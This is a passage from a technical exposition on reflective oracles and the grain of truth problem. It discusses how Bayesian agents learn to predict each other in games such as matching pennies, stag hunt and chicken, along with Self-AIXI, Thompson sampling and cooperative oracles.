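When Matcher gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1%, its forecast of heads stays below 1/2 even if Mismatcher always plays heads. Matcher therefore plays tails for certain, and Mismatcher wins by playing heads for certain. Because the true hypothesis gave heads a probability of 1, its weight rises to about 2% after one such round and 4% after another. The forecast can then reach 1/2, where heads and tails are equally good for Matcher, so the oracle has to randomise in the third round. As Matcher learns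 more, Mismatcher's probability of playing heads approaches 1/2.

Wyeth and colleagues give a related explanation. The players' forecasts include machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle completes these machines' probabilities. This gives it enough influence to make two actions exactly equal in value. But any completion is allowed for a machine that never halts, so completion alone doesn't explain why the values should be equal. In the example, they have to be equal because the oracle must also give correct answers about the players themselves.

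This explains how Bayesian players can end up randomising even though each has a deterministic best strategy. At a tie, Matcher could play heads every time and expect to do just as well. But a program following the rule "play heads at ties" would have to recognise exact ties, which it cannot do however many times it queries the oracle. A program can use a different threshold, such as playing heads when the forecast is above 0.499, but in the example this only moves the tie to 0.499, where the oracle randomises with *q* = 0.67.

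A player that could recognise ties and always play heads at them would expect to lose nothing by doing so. But its strategy would lie outside the class, so its opponent's prior might not contain a grain of truth, and the proof of convergence would no longer apply. The exact probabilities therefore come from how the players are built and which oracle they use, not from what the players want.

### Why the impossibility results do not apply

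Several economists had proved that learners like these cannot exist under apparently reasonable conditions. John Nachbar's results, from 1997 and 2005, cover repeated games such as matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player does badly if its opponent can foresee a definite move. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

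- players learn to predict each other;
- simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class;
- for every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomising one would take with at least some fixed probability;
- every player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Nachbar calls the condition about deterministic strategies *purity*. Matching pennies shows roughly why it causes trouble. A best reply randomises only between equally good actions, so a deterministic version that sticks to those actions is also a best reply. If the class contained such versions for both players, both players could use them and learn to predict each other's moves. But in matching pennies, the two players can't both predict each other's moves and choose the best replies.

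The oracle class meets every condition except purity. It contains the policy described earlier, which contradicts a different machine at each step, so no deterministic strategy in the class can follow it forever.

This is a convincing answer to Nachbar, because purity is not a requirement of rational play, only the assumption that definite versions of random strategies are available. In this model, the agent can't always tell that two actions are equally good, though a theorist may well expect a real agent to be able to settle on one of them.

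Dean Foster and Peyton Young consider games like matching pennies in which a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff before play begins. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players almost never randomise. If they don't randomise, they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Foster and Young's impossibility result is that, for almost all such payoffs, the players do not learn to predict each other and play does not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

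Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle can create the ties. Small changes in the payoffs shift a tie but don't remove it. Suppose Matcher wins $1.003 when both play tails and $1 when both play heads. Matcher is then indifferent if it thinks Mismatcher will play heads with probability 1.003/2.003, or about 0.5007. With a 10% weight on the truth, the oracle only needs to raise Mismatcher's probability of heads from 0.68 to about 0.69.

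Their other reply is that the class is countable, so players' payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. This saves the theorem but limits its scope. A number drawn from a continuous range almost never belongs to a given countable set, so for almost all of Foster and Young's payoffs, no machine with the oracle can represent the game exactly, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. How much this matters depends on whether one thinks of payoffs as real numbers with infinitely many digits or as numbers an agent can write down. Payoffs with finitely many digits cause no problem.

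### When the players do not know the game

Bayesian learning can fail if the players don't know what game they are playing. A player might believe that some untested action leads to disaster, never try it, and so never discover that it was safe. So in a general enough class of environments, Bayesian players are not guaranteed to become nearly optimal, however long they play.

For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current credences, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. It acts on a hypothesis with a credence of 5% about 5% of the time, so it explores even when exploring looks unwise.

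The agent keeps each hypothesis for an *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards count for only a small fraction of the total. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the remaining rewards fall below 1% of the total after 44 steps. The cutoff fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent keeps each later hypothesis for longer.

The drawn hypothesis works like a fixed seed, since the agent reuses it at every step until the next draw. Wyeth and colleagues also give a version in which the agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, with more weight on hypotheses that would have led to the actions it has taken since the original version's last draw. Because the agent remembers its own actions, both versions produce the same behaviour, much as a mixed strategy can be converted into an equivalent behaviour strategy by Kuhn's theorem.

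Under Thompson sampling, the agent randomises even without ties, giving up some expected utility by its own estimate so that it keeps learning. But it still plays the best reply to whichever hypothesis it draws, and when that hypothesis makes two actions equally good, the agent uses an oracle call to choose between them.

The players in this setting may not know at first that they have opponents. The game can be any computable game, repeated or not. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the probability that each player is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1 over time, and that some limit-computable strategies achieve this.

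This result was already in the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues. A longer treatment, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that the best policy for a Bayesian agent is still in the class of oracle machines even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. But the 2016 work did not solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in known repeated games. Leike and colleagues suggested that reflective oracles could meet the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but they did not prove this or construct the required class of strategies. They also wrote that all players must know that the others are Bayesian, which turned out to be unnecessary.

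Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing construction and proof nine years later. Wyeth joked in an online post, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, that their paper could have been called "A Formal Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem".

### Whether everyone can share one oracle

All these results assume that the players use the same reflective oracle. The players share its answer probabilities, but each call gets an independent answer. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it.

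Agents that use different reflective oracles can fail to coordinate. For example, two drivers approach each other, and each chooses the left or right side of the road. They are safe if they both choose left or both choose right. One reflective oracle makes both drivers choose left, and another makes both choose right. If the drivers use different oracles, each correctly predicts what the other would do if they shared an oracle, but one chooses left and the other chooses right, so they collide.

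Drivers who learn could recover from this mistake. An ordinary program can follow the strategy "always drive on the right", so that strategy belongs to the class for every reflective oracle, and a learner will eventually notice it. The problem is harder when an opponent's strategy involves the exact probabilities of a different oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes all of them computable. An opponent with a different oracle may therefore follow a strategy that a player's prior leaves out.

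A result by Kusum makes this problem less severe. It concerns a predictor that, like the forecaster ζ, dominates every hypothesis in the oracle class. If a program can compute upper and lower limits on the probability of each new bit, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the range between these limits, even when the true process lies outside the class. So if an opponent with a different oracle always plays heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a player could at least learn to forecast within about that range. But this isn't enough for equilibrium in matching pennies, where a forecast of 0.51 leads to a definite move.

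Wyeth and colleagues tentatively suggest that players might share an oracle if they belong to a common culture or are subagents of a single mind. They point out that people have limited computing power, so a person's reasoning about another person's reasoning must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. Members of a culture might learn to stop in the same way, for example by sharing expectations about who gives way on a narrow path, so they could plausibly agree on which of several equilibria to play. It is much less clear how a culture could settle the probability of an unfamiliar choice to infinitely many decimal places.

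The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself, because it can reasonably use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own actions and its surroundings. The class includes every environment that an ordinary program can generate, so the surroundings don't need to contain an oracle, and the agent doesn't have to agree on one with anyone else.

### Agents that are uncertain about their own future acts

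Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every environment a program could generate and plans the best course of action for all future time. Self-AIXI replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It keeps one set of credences about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it works out how well each action would turn out if it then behaved as it predicts it will, and chooses the best action.

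Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's choices approach those of AIXI. Their argument requires the agent's real policy to be among the policies it considers, so that it can learn to predict itself. This is a grain of truth problem with only one player, and they did not show that any class of policies solved it. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, showed that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle solves it.

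Accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose an agent can stay outside a room and receive 1/2, or go in and choose between a box worth 1 and an empty one. If it expects to choose the valuable box only 40% of the time, going in seems worth 0.4, so it stays outside. Its prediction that it will stay outside is correct, and it never finds out that it would have chosen the valuable box.

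An agent that planned two steps ahead would avoid this mistake, but a longer sequence of choices could trap it in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any fixed number of planning steps, an agent with a prior that favours simple hypotheses can fail to approach optimal behaviour, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that such failures would arise only in exotic cases. The agent fails even though its prior includes the right hypothesis (a grain of truth), because it never gathers evidence about the choices it avoids.

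Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy, which it updates only on its actions, separate from its beliefs about its environment, which it updates only on its observations. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead have a single set of credences about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. They update these credences on both their actions and their observations, so an agent can learn something about other agents from its own action.

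The paper proves that a prior favouring short programs always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment, whatever programming language one uses. Suppose each of two players takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two unrelated players then takes about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies of one player takes only slightly more than 1,000. Each extra bit halves a universe's weight, so the universe with two copies gets far more weight than it would if the agent treated the players as independent.

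These agents therefore reason evidentially and may cooperate with their copies. The paper proves that when several of them interact, they approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if they plan infinitely far ahead or if the number of steps they plan grows without limit. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. The probabilities learners settle on thus depend on their decision theory as well as their oracle.

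The paper also proposes an alternative to reflective oracles, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about the forecasts of one universal predictor, which considers universes containing the same oracle. The inductor leaves out the probability that a machine never halts instead of assigning it arbitrarily. But all agents that use it must have the same prior as well as the same oracle, whereas agents with different priors can share an ordinary reflective oracle. It also allows only a limited number of oracle calls for each action, so agents can't plan infinitely far ahead. The paper leaves open whether this predictor is unique for a given prior.

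### Choosing among equilibria

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the players' probabilities are the same under every reflective oracle. In games with more than one equilibrium, the probabilities can depend on the oracle. The same is true of the machine that repeats the oracle's answer about the machine's own output, which has three fixed points.

The stag hunt described earlier is an example. A hunter earns 3 for hunting hare, 4 for hunting stag if the other hunter does too, and nothing for hunting stag alone. If both hunters are causal agents that call the oracle, there are three equilibria, in which they both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunt stag with probability 3/4. When the other hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4, hunting stag earns 3/4 × 4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare. The hunters average 4 each in the first equilibrium and 3 each in the other two.

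The hunters' programs are the same in all three cases, but the oracle differs. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. Classical game theory doesn't explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium, whereas in the oracle model this shared expectation is built into the oracle. But the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't require it to select the better equilibrium, so the hunters may end up hunting hare.

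Some researchers have tried to define *cooperative oracles*, which select better outcomes. Suppose that in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player takes $1 or gives the other $3, both players run a program that gives with the same probability as its opponent. Any shared probability *c* is a fixed point, and each player earns 1 + 2*c* dollars. An ordinary reflective oracle might select *c* = 0, but a cooperative one should select *c* = 1 without any change to the programs. Taylor's program instead adds a small chance of giving outright, which removes every fixed point except *c* = 1.

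An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Choosing such an outcome is an obvious rule, but it rules out nothing if it counts every possible player. For example, if a jailer watching the prisoner's dilemma wants both prisoners to do as badly as possible, anything that helps the prisoners makes the jailer worse off, so every outcome is Pareto optimal.

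The proposed solution uses the dependencies between players. The jailer's payoff depends on what the prisoners do, but neither the prisoners' choices nor their payoffs depend on the jailer. A change of oracle counts as an improvement for a player if it makes that player better off, does not harm anyone that player depends on, and does not affect anyone who does not depend on that player. The oracle can therefore help the prisoners regardless of the effect on the jailer. The third condition stops the oracle from improving a stag hunt by making players in an unrelated game worse off.

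When a finite group of players depend only on each other, some reflective oracle leaves no such improvements. An infinite chain of players, each depending on the next, may have no best oracle. For these chains, the definition also accepts limits of the best oracles for finite groups.

A cooperative oracle can choose only among the fixed points that the players' programs allow. If both prisoners are causal agents, the only fixed point is for both to take, so no oracle can get them to give. A greedy program can also eliminate the good fixed points. Suppose one prisoner matches its opponent's probability of giving, and the other gives with a probability 0.01 lower than its opponent's, with a minimum of zero. Then the only fixed point is for neither to give.

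The right program can create fixed points better than any Nash equilibrium that treats the players alike. In the game of chicken, each of two drivers either swerves, which is worth 2, or goes straight, which is worth 3 if the other driver swerves and nothing if they crash. If both swerve with probability *s*, each expects

2*s* + 3*s*(1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 3*s*².

In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves with probability *s* = 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2. When both swerve with the same probability, each driver's expected payoff is highest at *s* = 5/6, where it equals 25/12, or about 2.08. If each driver runs a program that matches the other's probability of swerving, but always goes straight when that probability is above 5/6, then every shared probability up to 5/6 is a fixed point, and a cooperative oracle chooses 5/6. Against a causal agent that always swerves,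 the same program goes straight and earns 3.

The drivers' probability of swerving, 5/6, comes from two programs that respond to each other and an oracle that selects the best of their fixed points. It does not come from indifference between swerving and going straight. When the other driver swerves with probability 5/6, going straight is worth 2.5, which is more than swerving is worth.

Choosing a Pareto optimal outcome does not settle disagreements about how to share a gain. Suppose one player proposes how to split $100, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A responder who accepts anything will receive very little, while one who always insists on $90 will get nothing from a proposer who also insists on $90.

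The responder can get around this by deciding that $50 is fair and rejecting a lower offer of *x* dollars with probability (50 − *x*)/(100 − *x*). It then accepts an offer of $40 with probability 5/6, so the proposer expects 5/6 × $60 = $50. The proposer would get the same by offering $50, so it gains nothing by offering less. The responder has a reason to use an exact probability here because the proposer responds to the responder's policy. A proposer who sincerely thinks a 60–40 split is fair still gets a deal most of the time, though the responder then expects only about $33. The rule works for any amount the responder considers fair, but neither Pareto optimality nor the oracle determines that amount.
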